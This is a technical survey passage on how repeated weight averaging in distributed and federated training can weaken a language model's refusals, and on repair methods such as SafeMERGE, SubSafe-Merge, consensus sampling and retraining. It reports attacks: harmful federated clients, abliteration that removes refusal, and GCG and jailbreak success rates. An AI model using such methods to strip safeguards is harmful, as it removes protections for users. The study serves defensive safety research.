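Replica 1 stops refusing between the two synchronisations because it has lost half of its own refusal weight and not yet gained any of replica 2's. This can happen only if the replicas store the same behaviour in different fragments, which is less likely when they start from the same weights.

In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each replica selects which weights to send. In most of the experiments, a replica sends about 3% of its weights, those with the largest accumulated changes, to half the replicas in the run. The receiver averages its own value for each weight with any values it receives for that weight, so different weights in one model can be averages over different replicas. Changes that a replica does not send remain in a buffer and count towards later selections. If a few refusal examples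 produced only small changes, those changes might take longer to reach other replicas, but nobody appears to have tested this.

LoRA stores each correction to a weight matrix as a product BA of two smaller matrices, and averaging B and A separately is not the same as averaging the corrections. If one replica has B = 1 and A = 3 and another has B = 3 and A = 1, both apply a correction of 3, but the separate averages are 2 and 2, which give a correction of 4. The difference is small if the replicas start each round from the same B and A and change them only slightly.

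Which replicas take part in an average can also affect quality. In one experiment with Decoupled DiLoCo, eight replicas of a two-billion-parameter model ran on hardware of different speeds. The mean score on image tasks was 37.6 when the server waited for all eight replicas and 25.7 when it proceeded as soon as one had reported. Adding a short wait for the others raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any hardware idle.

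### How far replicas drift between averages

The margin bound from the theory of nonconvex constraints limits the cost of one average to (β/2)Ξ², where β is the curvature of the refusal margin and Ξ² the consensus distance. Longer intervals between averages give replicas more time to drift apart. For a simplified form of training, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues derive a limit on the mean squared distance between pairs of replicas. This quantity is twice Ξ², so for DiLoCo their limit becomes

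Ξ² ≤ η²σ²H,

where η is the learning rate of local training, σ² bounds the variance of its gradients, and H is the number of local steps. The limit on Ξ² grows in proportion to H, so the limit on the distance itself grows with √H.

The experiments used a different optimiser from the derivation, but the measured distances fit this pattern closely. The table gives results for DiLoCo with eight replicas of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The third column shows the first measurement scaled up by √H.

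| Steps between averages | Largest mean distance from the average | Expected from √H | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 | – | 18.65 |
| 500 | 148.1 | 146.5 | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 204.2 | 207.1 | 28.17 |

The same model reached a perplexity of 17.53 when gradients were averaged at every step. If the curvature stayed the same, averaging every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 would increase the worst-case reduction in refusal from each average about tenfold.

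The learning rate also matters. Kolehmainen and colleagues found that the spread of weights across replicas during NoLoCo training peaked near the end of warm-up, when the learning rate was highest, and shrank as the learning rate fell (correlation 0.91–0.97). The last averages of a run are therefore likely to be the least risky, which helps because the released model is often an average that receives no further training.

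### Repair and accumulation

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues saw signs of repair in their systems that do not synchronise replicas exactly. The output distance between the replicas and their average jumped just after each outer step and fell during the local steps that followed, while the weight distance did the opposite. They conclude that outer updates cause most of the short-term instability and that local training then stabilises the models.

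The measurements of this recovery used ordinary text, which is also what the replicas were training on. Refusal would recover in the same way only if the local data contained something that teaches it.

Suppose a model starts with a refusal margin of 2 on some prompt. Each averaging step lowers the margin by 0.1, and local training then recovers a fixed share of the total margin lost so far.

| Share recovered per round | Result |
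|---|---|
| 50% | The margin settles at 1.8 after each average |
| 2% | The model starts to comply after 26 rounds |
| None | The margin reaches zero after 20 rounds |

In general, the accumulated loss levels off at the loss from one averaging step divided by the fraction recovered in each round. Here the model keeps refusing only if local training recovers more than 5% of the accumulated loss in each round.

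Without any recovery, frequent averaging has no advantage over a single merge in this worst case. Since Ξ² grows in proportion to the number of local steps, the damage from a single merge after 20 rounds of separate training could be 20 × 0.1 = 2, the same as the total from 20 small averages. This assumes the curvature is the same over long and short distances. If distant replicas lie on opposite sides of an unsafe region, a late merge could do much more damage, and regular averaging would help by keeping the replicas close together.

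Repeated averaging also changes which models a failure affects. After a bad final merge, the source models still exist and still refuse. In DiLoCo, all replicas restart from the shared model, so they all inherit any loss of refusal, and developers would need to notice the loss and return to an earlier checkpoint. In a gossip system, a bad average at first affects only the replicas that took part in it, and later exchanges can either dilute the error or spread it.

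### Results from language-model training

The training systems of 2025 and 2026 perform nearly as well on standard measures of quality as full synchronisation, which averages gradients across all replicas at every step. The table shows how much higher their perplexity was than with full synchronisation. The percentages for GASLoC and SPICE are converted from the published losses.

| Method and source | Parameters | Replicas | Steps between averages | Extra perplexity |
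|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 8 | 100 | 6.4% |
| Background average plus random pairs, same source | 1.5 billion | 8 | 100 | 7.2% |
| Random pairs only, same source | 1.5 billion | 8 | 100 | 10.5% |
| NoLoCo, Kolehmainen and colleagues | 6.8 billion | 16 | 50 | 5.7% |
| GASLoC with two partners | 551 million | 16 | 30 | 8.3% |
| SPICE | 134 million | 128 | 1 | 6.2% |
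| SPICE | 7 billion | 8 | 1 | 0.6% |

The studies differ in data, training length and model size, so the table's rows can't be used to rank the methods. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Under the same conditions as the NoLoCo result in the table, DiLoCo had 10.2% extra perplexity. But DiLoCo averaged every 100 steps and NoLoCo every 50, which may explain part of the difference. In the GASLoC experiment, DiLoCo had 3.0% extra perplexity, less than gossip.

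More replicas usually made the result worse. For the 134-million-parameter model, the loss of GASLoC with two partners rose from 3.19 with 8 replicas to 3.37 with 128. The loss of SPICE, which uses more partners as the number of replicas grows, rose only from 3.19 to 3.23. In the NoLoCo experiments, the largest gaps appeared when 16 replicas trained the smallest model (125 million parameters). On one of the two datasets, its perplexity was about 30% higher than with full synchronisation.

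*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* covers larger models and more tests. Its dense models have 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and train as eight replicas. After training on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model had a mean score of 69.8 on seven text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for full synchronisation. On seven image benchmarks, the mean scores were 58.8 and 58.7 respectively. The differences remained small when the researchers simulated frequent hardware failures.

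These experiments measured general ability, prediction error and training speed, and two also measured the distance between replicas. Cagnasso and colleagues report results from two multiple-choice tests of common sense for the 7-billion-parameter SPICE model. None of the main experiments tested refusal, which is understandable because they cover pretraining and most models learn to refuse afterwards.

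### Large runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants pretrained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join or leave during the run, and a validation system assessed the contributions. The training method, SparseLoCo, resembles DiLoCo but compresses the changes that replicas exchange. The model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size on standard tests. Its developers then used supervised fine-tuning to make a chat version, which also performs competitively.

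Averaging during pretraining cannot undo later refusal training, but it could affect how well the model learns from that training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports a possible example of this kind of effect in a small open-source chat model. Pretraining with DiLoCo reached a competitive loss, but after mid-training and supervised fine-tuning the model scored worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Using fully synchronised training for the later stages did not close the gap.

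The paper attributes this to an irreversible drift in the model's internal representations. Decoupled DiLoCo, by contrast, reports that its form of pretraining does not hinder post-training. Differences in model size or settings might explain the disagreement. Still, the nanochat result is a reason not to infer later behaviour from pretraining loss, and safety training is one of the later stages that might suffer.

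Distributed post-training could be more directly relevant to refusal. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that the company post-trained across 24 nodes connected over the internet. The company also trained a version with the usual centralised method for comparison. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Hermes 4.3 36B*, the distributed version scored higher on all 12 benchmarks, including 77.9 against 73.9 for following instructions.

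The card also reports a refusal benchmark, which measures how often a model answers questions from categories that other models commonly refuse. Hermes 4.3 answered 74.6% of them, or 72.3% when it reasoned first. Nous Research wanted fewer refusals, so it considers a high score a success. The card has no separate score for the centralised version, so it cannot show whether distributed training changed refusal.

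Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about the effects of averaging weights, because the nodes exchanged gradients during training. The Tulu 3 team did average the weights of safety-trained models, but only after the runs had ended.

### Federated fine-tuning with harmless data

The closest measurements of refusal under repeated averaging come from federated fine-tuning. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for 100 rounds with ten clients, each holding 500 examples. In each round, the server picked three clients at random, each of them took 10 local steps with LoRA, and the server averaged their updates.

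Tao and colleagues tested the shared model on harmful requests from AdvBench. They scored its answers by matching patterns in the text and, separately, with MD-Judge, a language model that judges whether an answer is safe. The table gives the percentages of safe answers. Harmless clients trained on real conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and harmful clients trained on examples from BeaverTails.

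| Harmless data | Harmful clients | Safe by pattern matching | Safe by MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 0 of 10 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 2 of 10 | 60.8 | 20.8 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3 of 10 | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| WildChat | 0 of 10 | 84.8 | 53.9 |
| WildChat | 2 of 10 | 52.5 | 10.6 |
| WildChat | 3 of 10 | 49.4 | 7.9 |

The rows without harmful clients are the most relevant to averaging. MD-Judge still rated about a quarter of the answers unsafe in one of these conditions and almost half in the other. Tao and colleagues report each condition twice because they also ran comparisons with a second source of harmful data. The repeated scores differ by at most 2.5 points, so the 22-point gap between LMSYS-Chat and WildChat is unlikely to be noise.

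The averaging was the same in both cases, so the gap must come from the conversations. Fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect even without averaging. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports further examples in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics problems, film reviews or code.

Averaging may also have contributed to the unsafe answers, but the main results cannot separate its effect from that of fine-tuning. They don't include scores for the model before fine-tuning, for a model trained on all the clients' data in one place, or for the clients' own models just before an average. If the clients' own models refused requests that the shared model then answered, averaging would be the likely cause.

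Adding refusal examples to every client's data might prevent most of the loss of safety. In the federated experiment in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each client had 500 instruction examples, and 15 of them (3%) were safety training data. Without malicious clients, the shared model scored 95 for safety, as rated by MD-Judge.

This is the closest result to a positive one for repeatedly averaging replicas that all receive safety training. It fits the simple model above, in which local training restores what each average removes, but it is only an overall score, which can hide the loss of individual refusals. The instruction data also differed from Tao and colleagues' data, so the 15 safety examples may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

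### Harmful clients and robust averaging

With LMSYS-Chat data, two harmful clients out of ten reduced the MD-Judge score from 75.8 to 20.8. This shows how far a minority of clients can move a shared model over many rounds. It does not contradict any guarantee about safe replicas, since some of these replicas were trained to comply with harmful requests.

Random selection of clients gives that minority more influence than its size suggests. If three of ten clients are harmful and each round uses three clients, the chance of drawing only harmless ones is 35/120, or 29%. At least one harmful client therefore takes part in about 71 of every 100 rounds, and harmful clients are the majority in about 18.

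Robust averaging rules are supposed to limit such influence. Multi-Krum, for example, keeps updates that lie close to one another, and the trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each weight before averaging. Tao and colleagues tested seven such rules on four combinations of harmless and harmful data, with three harmful clients out of ten. In one combination with LMSYS-Chat, the best rule improved the MD-Judge score from 14.8 under ordinary averaging to 20.6, the highest score any rule reached. In the other, the best rule improved the score from 12.3 to 15.4. Neither combination with WildChat showed a meaningful gain.

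Rules that follow the majority will fail in rounds where most of the selected clients are harmful. Tao and colleagues add that many rules are based on the assumption that harmless updates lie close together or that harmful ones stand out clearly, but often neither is true of LoRA updates to language models. Updates from harmless clients with different data may differ as much from one another as from a harmful client's update.

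The paper's own defence, Safe-FedLLM, examines the updates with a small classifier trained beforehand on labelled examples of harmless and harmful updates. It then gives less weight in the average to clients whose updates look harmful. Its strongest version scored 77.1, about the same as training without harmful clients, in the setting where ordinary averaging scored 14.8 and the best robust rule scored 20.6.

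The classifier learned from the same sources of harmful data that it later had to detect, so other kinds might be harder to recognise. It also needs retraining for each base model. More importantly for averaging, such a filter only removes bad contributions, so it doesn't help when every client's model refuses but their average does not.

### What loss curves miss about rare prompts

Most studies of repeated averaging measure success by loss on held-out text, mainly web pages and online discussions. This loss can change very little when a model stops refusing, as the earlier example of one harmful request in 10,000 showed.

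Averaging can stop a model from refusing while barely raising its loss, even when the loss is measured on refusals. Suppose a standard refusal is 100 tokens long and its first token decides whether the model refuses or complies. If averaging lowers the probability of that token from 99% to 1%, its loss rises by about 4.6. The other 99 tokens may remain just as predictable, because the loss for each is calculated with the preceding refusal text given. The mean loss over the refusal would then rise by only 0.046, although the model now complies almost every time.

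In a validation set where refusals make up 3% of the tokens, the total loss would rise by about 0.0014. The losses for the smaller SPICE models have only two decimal places, so they would usually not show a change this small. Output distance has a similar weakness when researchers average it over many tokens of ordinary text.

If refusal drops after an average and recovers during local training, a test at the end of the local steps would miss the drop. Researchers could sample answers to the same harmful prompts from every replica just before an average, from the averaged model, and from every replica again after the next local steps. The difference between the first two measurements would show what averaging changed, and the third would show how much of that change local training reversed.

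## Tests of methods that restore refusal after averaging

Projected consensus moves each replica back into its constraint set after every average. Nobody can compute this projection for refusal, so the available repair methods replace the set of safe models with something easier to handle, such as a known safe model, a subspace of the weights or a list of prompts. The convergence proofs for projected consensus require an exact or nearly exact projection onto a convex set in which every model is acceptable, so they don't apply to these substitutes.

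Researchers designed most of these repairs for chat models damaged by fine-tuning or an unsafe merge. The same operations can be applied to an average of replicas, but none of the experiments below tested a case where every replica refused but their average did not.

### Moving back towards the aligned model

The simplest repair mixes a damaged model with the aligned model it came from. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use. They then merged each fine-tuned model θ with its starting point θ₀:

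θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ.

They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that scored best on the task's validation data, so the method used no safety data. On AdvBench, merging lowered the attack success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. In the most extreme case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on medical conversations, the rate fell from 30.1% to 0.3%, and the medical score rose slightly.

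The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.2% for Llama-3 and 9.1% for Qwen2.5.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama-3, fine-tuned | Llama-3, merged | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 4.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Programming | 11.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
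| Tool use | 3.5 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Merging with SLERP left the medical Llama-3 model at 24.3% on the same list, compared with 4.1% for linear merging. The two methods are almost identical for models this close together, so the difference probably arose because the validation data led to a different λ for each. Choosing λ for its task score can therefore leave much of the lost safety unrestored. The same kind of mixing restored little safety in SkillSafe-Bench, where a Mistral mixture with 60% of the chat model was almost as unsafe as the fine-tuned version.

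Here, the aligned model represents the whole safe set. If a convex set X contains a ball of radius δ around a point c, and a model lies at distance d from X, then moving the model a fraction d/(d + δ) of the way to c is guaranteed to bring it into X. With d = 1 and δ = 3, a quarter of the way is enough. Nedić and colleagues also use this result in their convergence-rate proof. For refusal, nobody knows d or δ, and if the safe set isn't convex, the path to the aligned model can lead through unsafe models. Moving all the way to the aligned model always restores its refusals but discards everything learned since.

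To repair an average of replicas this way, developers would mix it with the model the replicas started from. This makes sense only if that model already refuses. If the replicas learned to refuse after they separated, mixing in their starting point would weaken refusal further.

### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only the parts of a model that a geometric test flags as unsafe. They work with LoRA, so each fine-tuned weight matrix has a separate correction ΔW. The method has four steps:

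1. Fine-tune a second copy of the chat model on 100 to 2,500 safety examples, which gives a safe correction ΔWₛ for each matrix.
2. For each matrix, subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment change V, and compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the task correction ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔWₛ. Otherwise keep ΔW.

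With α at 0.7 or 0.8, the blended matrices remain mostly task-trained. The test flagged 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the DirectHarm prompts after fine-tuning on mathematics. SafeInstruct adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data, and SafeLoRA projects the flagged corrections instead of blending them.

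| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | SafeInstruct | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

Math accuracy either improved or stayed within half a point of the fine-tuned model's. Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat models, so SafeMERGE did more than restore lost refusals. The safe corrections add new safety training, and on their own they had already reduced these three models' rate of harmful answers to about 6–7%.

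Djuhera and colleagues also compared SafeMERGE with a version of Farn and colleagues' method. With that version, 13.5% of Llama-3.1's answers and 17.7% of Qwen-2.5's were still harmful. The comparison may be unfair, because Djuhera and colleagues' formula adds half of the chat model's weights to the full fine-tuned weights, whereas Farn and colleagues take a weighted average.

The cosine test is a weak substitute for a safe set. Suppose a correction has two coordinates and the alignment change is V = (1, 0), so that C keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. The correction (−1, 0) undoes alignment but gets a perfect cosine of 1, because applying C leaves it unchanged. The formula Djuhera and colleagues give assigns an update and its opposite the same score, although they describe the test as catching updates opposed to the safety direction.

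The corrections that pass the test don't form a convex set either. With a threshold of 0.7, (1, 0.9) passes with a cosine of 0.74 and (−0.8, 0.7) passes with 0.75, but their average, (0.1, 0.8), fails with 0.12. The blending step also isn't a projection, because a blended matrix might still fail the test. So no convergence theorem would apply, even if passing the test guaranteed refusal.

The choice of matrices still matters in practice. When Djuhera and colleagues selected them by Euclidean distance instead, Llama-3.1's accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% for the original chat model, and 17.4% of its answers were harmful. They tuned the settings on the test prompts, as earlier studies had done, but a check on held-out data for one model gave similar results.

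### SubSafe-Merge

SubSafe-Merge, the repair that Ma and colleagues published with SkillSafe-Bench in August 2026, tries to remove the part of a task vector that weakens refusal. It requires an "abliterated" copy of the chat model, meaning one whose weights have been edited to remove refusal. The difference between the two models' weights shows which changes destroy refusal. In each layer, the strongest directions of this difference (its top singular vectors) define a safety subspace 𝒮.

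The merge then adds only the part of each task vector τᵢ that is perpendicular to 𝒮:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ P⊥τᵢ,

where P⊥ removes the component in 𝒮. For example, if 𝒮 is the first of two coordinates and the task vector is (−3, 2), the merge uses (0, 2).

To check 𝒮, Ma and colleagues removed its strongest direction from Qwen's own weights. The attack success rate rose from 20% to 64%, while scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by about a point. Refusal in this model therefore depends on that direction.

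They then merged three chat models with uncensored versions at λ = 0.6. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Chat model | Test | Chat model alone | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Fixed requests | 19.5 | 46.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen | GCG | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama | Fixed requests | 17.0 | 30.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama | GCG | 22 | 34 | 16 |
| Mistral | Fixed requests | 48.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
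| Mistral | GCG | 50 | 68 | 66 |

On fixed requests, all three models returned to about the level of their original chat models. Qwen and Llama also did so under the adaptive attack GCG, but Mistral hardly improved. GCG had a lower success rate against the repaired Qwen model than against the chat model, but this is probably not a real gain, because jailbreak templates succeeded on 76% of requests to each.

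This was an easy test. The uncensored models were made with the same recipe as the abliterated copies that define 𝒮, so more than 99% of their task vectors' squared length lay in 𝒮. For Qwen, the projection left about 8% of the task vector's length, and λ = 0.6 reduced this to 5%. The repaired model was therefore almost the original chat model, which explains why its refusals and mathematics score were nearly the same. A harder test would use a donor that had lost its refusals but also learned a useful skill. The projection would probably preserve the skill, since the task vectors for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law each had only about 0.1% of their squared length in 𝒮.

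### Whether safety occupies one subspace

Ma and colleagues also merged Qwen with models that had lost refusal in other ways. The attack success rates below are for fixed requests, on which Qwen scored about 20% before merging.

| Model merged into Qwen | Share of its task vector in 𝒮 | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated by the same recipe | 99% | 46% | 18% |
| Abliterated by another recipe | 32% | 62% | 42% |
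| Fine-tuned on ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 3.4% | 28% | 29% |
| Uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | 0.1% | 47% | 45% |

The repair failed on the last model, which complied with 63% of requests on its own. The drop from 47% to 45% is no larger than the differences between identical merges elsewhere in the experiment, and the GCG rate fell only from 62% to 60%.

Refusal depends on more than the subspace 𝒮. Changes within 𝒮 can destroy refusal, but this donor's update destroyed it while lying almost entirely outside 𝒮. Removing the small part inside 𝒮 made no clear difference.

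A subspace estimated from one damaged model could miss the damage in another if refusal depends on two steps in sequence. Suppose the refusal score is a × b, where a measures how well the model detects harm and b measures how strongly detection leads to refusal, and the model refuses if the score is above 1. With a = b = 2, the score is 4, and setting either a or b to zero makes the model comply. These two changes are at right angles, so a subspace estimated from a model with a = 0 would miss the damage in a model with b = 0.

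Ponkshe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing updates. The main directions of harmful updates overlapped more with those of mathematics training than with those of alignment. If safety had its own subspace, one would expect harmful fine-tuning to change the same directions as safety training, since it undoes that training. They also found no safety subspace when they examined each layer separately.

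Ponkshe and colleagues' result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' check on Qwen, in which removing one direction broke refusal but left other abilities intact. A narrow direction can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient for it. The two studies also examined different changes, since Ponkshe and colleagues derived their subspaces from all of alignment or safety training, while an abliterated copy differs from the original model by one targeted edit.

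SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge also treat their subspaces in opposite ways. SafeMERGE intervenes when an update overlaps too little with the alignment change, while SubSafe-Merge removes the part of an update that lies in 𝒮. Both reported success, which is hard to explain if each had found the single region that stores safety.

Ma and colleagues compared SubSafe-Merge with a method they call SafeMERGE and found similar results on fixed requests and jailbreak templates. Their version of SafeMERGE deletes a layer's update when too much of it lies in 𝒮, and it uses no safe model. This reverses the criterion in the original SafeMERGE by Djuhera and colleagues, so the comparison provides little evidence about the original method.

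SubSafe-Merge projects exactly onto a convex set, the models whose change from θ₀ has no component in 𝒮. Projecting before or after plain averaging gives the same result. The theory of consensus therefore fully covers this constraint, but models that satisfy it can still comply with harmful requests, as the merge with the last donor did.

### Choosing merge weights with safety data

Developers can search for values of the averaging weights wᵢ that preserve refusal. Hammoud and colleagues propose a method in which an uncensored model writes harmful questions and every source model answers them. A judge picks out the refusals, and one refusal per question becomes the target answer. The method discards questions that no source refuses. The sources also generate questions and answers in their specialist fields. The method then searches for weights that make the averaged model likely to produce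 both sets of answers.

The table compares the percentage of safe answers for searches with and without the safety data. The second column shows the search without that data.

| Source models and method | Specialist data only | With safety data | Safest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM, TIES | 79.8 | 96.0 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM, LM-Cocktail | 92.6 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH, TIES | 61.6 | 78.1 | 91.5 |
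| Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH, TIES | 49.1 | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH, LM-Cocktail | 62.3 | 65.3 | 91.6 |

Accuracy in the specialist fields stayed about the same or improved. For the first pair, 200 examples of each kind were enough to reach 95.6%. But part of the gain came from fixing a poor search, since the grid search for the three-model TIES merge had done almost as well without safety data. For Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM, replacing the generated specialist questions with real ones raised the score from 79.8% to 89.7% without safety data.

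LLaMA-Guard-2 both selected the refusals for the search and scored the final models, so the search may have adapted to the judge's mistakes. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) applies a similar search to medical models that process images as well as text. It removes the overlap between a safety vector and a medical task vector, then combines them, using an evolutionary search to set how much of each to use.

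This method uses a low loss on a list of questions in place of the safe set. The loss need not be convex in the weights wᵢ, so a search can settle on a poor mixture, and a model with a low loss on the list may still comply with other requests. If all the replicas refuse, an acceptable solution always exists, because the search can put all the weight on one replica, which would preserve refusal but involve no averaging.

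### Retraining after averaging

Developers can also train the averaged model to refuse again. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) recommends this as a last step before releasing a model trained by federated averaging. The server fine-tunes the shared model for a few steps on safety examples mixed with ordinary examples that help keep it useful. A server without suitable data can have the model generate both kinds.

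The safe models that Djuhera and colleagues trained for SafeMERGE show roughly how much data this takes. Qwen-2-7B's rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm fell from 18.2% to 15.5% with 100 safety examples and to 6.8% with 500, but was higher, at 9.2%, with 2,500. These were intact chat models, and a badly damaged average might need more data.

Here the loss on particular examples is a proxy for the safe set. The convergence results for inexact projection don't apply to this step, because nothing bounds the error in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

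### Picking one replica for each response

A system can avoid the problem of weight space by keeping all the replicas and combining their outputs. The simplest version picks one replica at random for each response. If replica i refuses a prompt with probability pᵢ and the system picks it with probability wᵢ, the system refuses with probability

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

If every pᵢ is at least 95%, this average is too. This holds exactly, regardless of how far apart the replicas' weights are or which attack produced the prompt.

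Averaging the replicas' output probabilities preserves refusal because refusal is a convex constraint on those probabilities, even if it is not one on weights. It also preserves the average refusal rate. If two replicas each refuse 95 of 100 prompts but fail on different ones, averaging their probabilities gives an expected 95 refusals, whereas averaging their weights could give only 90 in the linear example.

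Random picking can also produce a usable chatbot. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) reports that choosing randomly among three models with 6–13 billion parameters outperformed ChatGPT in tests with users of the CHAI platform. In a conversation, however, each replica continues from replies that other replicas wrote. The guarantee then holds only if every replica refuses after that whole history, which single-prompt tests do not establish.

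### Averaging next-token probabilities

An ensemble can instead average the replicas' probabilities for each next token. If every replica assigns at least 95% probability to tokens that begin a refusal, the average does too. The same holds at any later point if every replica meets this condition after the same preceding text. This does not guarantee that the ensemble refuses as often as its members.

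Suppose replica A always answers a harmful request with "I cannot" and replica B always answers "Sorry, no". After "I", which B never writes on its own, B would continue with "can" and comply. After "Sorry", A would continue with "for the delay" and comply. The ensemble starts with "I" or "Sorry" with equal probability. One replica then continues the refusal and the other complies, so the ensemble refuses only half the time.

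Replicas with the same safety training probably use similar phrases, so such a large loss is unlikely. But testing each replica's own answers can't rule it out, because those tests don't measure how one replica continues another's opening words.

### Requiring replicas to agree

Random picking preserves the replicas' average risk, so a single unsafe replica can still do harm. If one of ten always complies, the system complies at least 10% of the time. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that limits the influence of such a model. It takes k models, a number s of models assumed to be safe, and a limit R on the number of attempts:

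1. Pick a model at random and generate a candidate response.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest values divided by the mean of all k.
4. If the system rejects the candidate, try again. After R rejections, give no answer.

For example, with k = 3 and s = 2, the system accepts a response 95% of the time if the models give it probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. It accepts the response only 3% of the time if one unsafe model gives it a probability of 0.1 and the other two give it 0.001.

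Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the safest s models. This bound holds for every prompt and every definition of an unsafe response. If R is 10 and that average is 0.1%, the bound is 1%. A larger R weakens the guarantee but makes the system less likely to give no answer.

The method works poorly when safe models rarely assign similar probabilities to the same response, which can happen even with ordinary language models. Replicas of one base model probably agree more often. But Chang and colleagues found that they tend to fail on the same jailbreaks, and the method cannot help when all the models comply. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the approach by excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

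### Memory and computing costs

All the output methods keep every replica, which costs memory and in some cases computation as well.

| Method with n replicas | Models stored | Work for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 1 | One model generates it |
| Random picking | n | One model generates it |
| Averaging next-token probabilities | n | All n models process every token |
| Consensus sampling | n | One model generates each candidate and all n score it, for up to R candidates |

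A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so eight full replicas take up about 112 gigabytes. If the replicas differ only in their LoRA corrections, they can share the base model. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, these corrections were 0.5–1% of the model's size, so eight of them would add only 4–8%. Random picking also requires extra computation in long conversations, because a newly picked replica has to process the earlier text.

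Combining outputs is also an option only for the finished system. It cannot replace the averaging during DiLoCo or gossip training, because that averaging must produce new weights for training to continue from.

### Comparing the repairs

The table shows typical results, and the measures differ between rows.

| Method | What it needs | What it restored or preserved | Adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
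| Mixing with the aligned starting model | A starting model that refuses | Attack success 30.1% → 0.3% (Llama-3, medical) | None |
| SafeMERGE | Aligned and unaligned models, 100–2,500 safety examples | Harmful answers 28.3% → 8.8% (Llama-3.1, mathematics) | None |
| SubSafe-Merge | An abliterated copy of the chat model | Attack success 46% → 18% with the same recipe, 47% → 45% after ordinary uncensoring (Qwen) | GCG, templates and a multi-turn attack |
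| Choosing weights with safety data | Harmful questions, a source that refuses them, many trial merges | Safe answers 79.8% → 96.0% (Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM) | None |
| Retraining | Safety data and further training | Harmful answers 18.2% → 6.8% (Qwen-2, without averaging) | None |
| Random picking | All replicas at run time | The replicas' mean refusal probability, by proof | Not needed for the proof, but needed to find each replica's refusal probability |

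EnchTable, which transfers safety training between models, is the only earlier weight-merging repair that Ma and colleagues name as tested against adaptive attacks. Such tests matter because a repair can work on fixed requests and still fail under an adaptive attack, as theirs did on Mistral under GCG.

Mixing with the aligned starting model is the easiest of these repairs to try on an average of replicas, because developers already have that model and need no safety data. They would have to choose λ by testing both refusal and task performance. If no value of λ gives an acceptable result, developers who can keep all the replicas can still preserve refusal by random picking.
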